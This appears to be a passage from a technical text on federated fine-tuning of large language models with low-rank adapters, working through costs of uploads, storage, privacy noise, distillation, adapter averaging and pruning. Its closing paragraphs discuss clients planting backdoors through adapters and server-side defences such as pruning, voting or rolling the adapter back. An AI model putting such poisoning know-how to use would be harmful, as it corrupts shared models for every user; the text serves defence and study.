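### Adapters for large language models

Clients that fine-tune a large language model often can't train or send all its parameters. They can instead train adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen base model. Low-rank adaptation, a common form, represents the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, $BA$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the two thin matrices contain $8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$ numbers instead of 16.8 million.

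Suppose the base model has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The adapter modifies two matrices in each layer and has 4.2 million parameters. The figures below are calculated for this model, not measured.

| Cost | Whole model | Adapter only |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one client's upload, at 16 bits per number | 14 GB | 8.4 MB |
| Storage for ten client models | 140 GB | 84 MB, plus one base model of 14 GB |
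| Length of the noise for ten clients, with $S = 1$ and a noise multiplier of 1 | 8,367 | 205 |

Communication, storage and noise all decrease substantially. The noise vector is shorter than the 335 calculated earlier for ResNet-18, but it would still be 205 times as long as the largest possible average update. Adding equal noise to $A$ and $B$ also affects the model unequally, because the matrices are multiplied together.

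Distillation doesn't get the same saving. Each teacher has a different adapter, so the server has to run the whole base model once for each teacher, at about 7 billion multiply-adds per token (a word or part of one). Training the student costs about two passes instead of three, because the server doesn't calculate changes to the frozen weights. With ten teachers and 10,000 reference texts of 500 tokens each, one epoch takes

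$$(10 + 2) \times 10{,}000 \times 500 \times 7 \times 10^9 = 4.2 \times 10^{17}$$

multiply-adds. If ten clients each train for two epochs on 500 such texts, they need $7 \times 10^{16}$ in total. The server therefore does six times as much work as the clients, compared with just over four times in the image example.

Storing the teachers' outputs also becomes harder. An image classifier with ten classes produces ten logits per image, but a language model produces one for every token in its vocabulary at every position in the text. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the averaged logits for these texts would take 320 GB at 16 bits each. Keeping only the 50 largest logits at each position would reduce this to about 1.5 GB, but the student would learn nothing about the less likely tokens.

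Averaging adapters is more complicated than averaging whole models because, if the server averages the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately, the product of the averages generally differs from the average of the products. For example, if one client has $A = B = 1$ and another has $A = B = 3$, the average product is 5, but the product of the averages is 4. The server can average the products exactly, but with ten clients the resulting matrix can have a rank of up to 80, which is too high for an adapter of rank 8. Distillation avoids this problem by training a new adapter of the right size.

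The server could prune individual components of the adapter instead of neurons in the base model. With 64 adapted matrices of rank 8, it would have 512 components to rank. But testing 50 pruning levels on 1,000 texts would take about $1.75 \times 10^{17}$ multiply-adds, and saved outputs would help little because the adapter affects every layer. CRFL's voting would be even less practical because it would need 1,000 runs of the base model for each token.

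If the base model is clean and clients can change only the adapter, the server can remove every backdoor they planted by deleting the adapter. This takes very little computation but also discards all the federated training, so it makes sense to keep earlier versions of the adapter and return to one from before the attack, if the operator can tell when the attack began.
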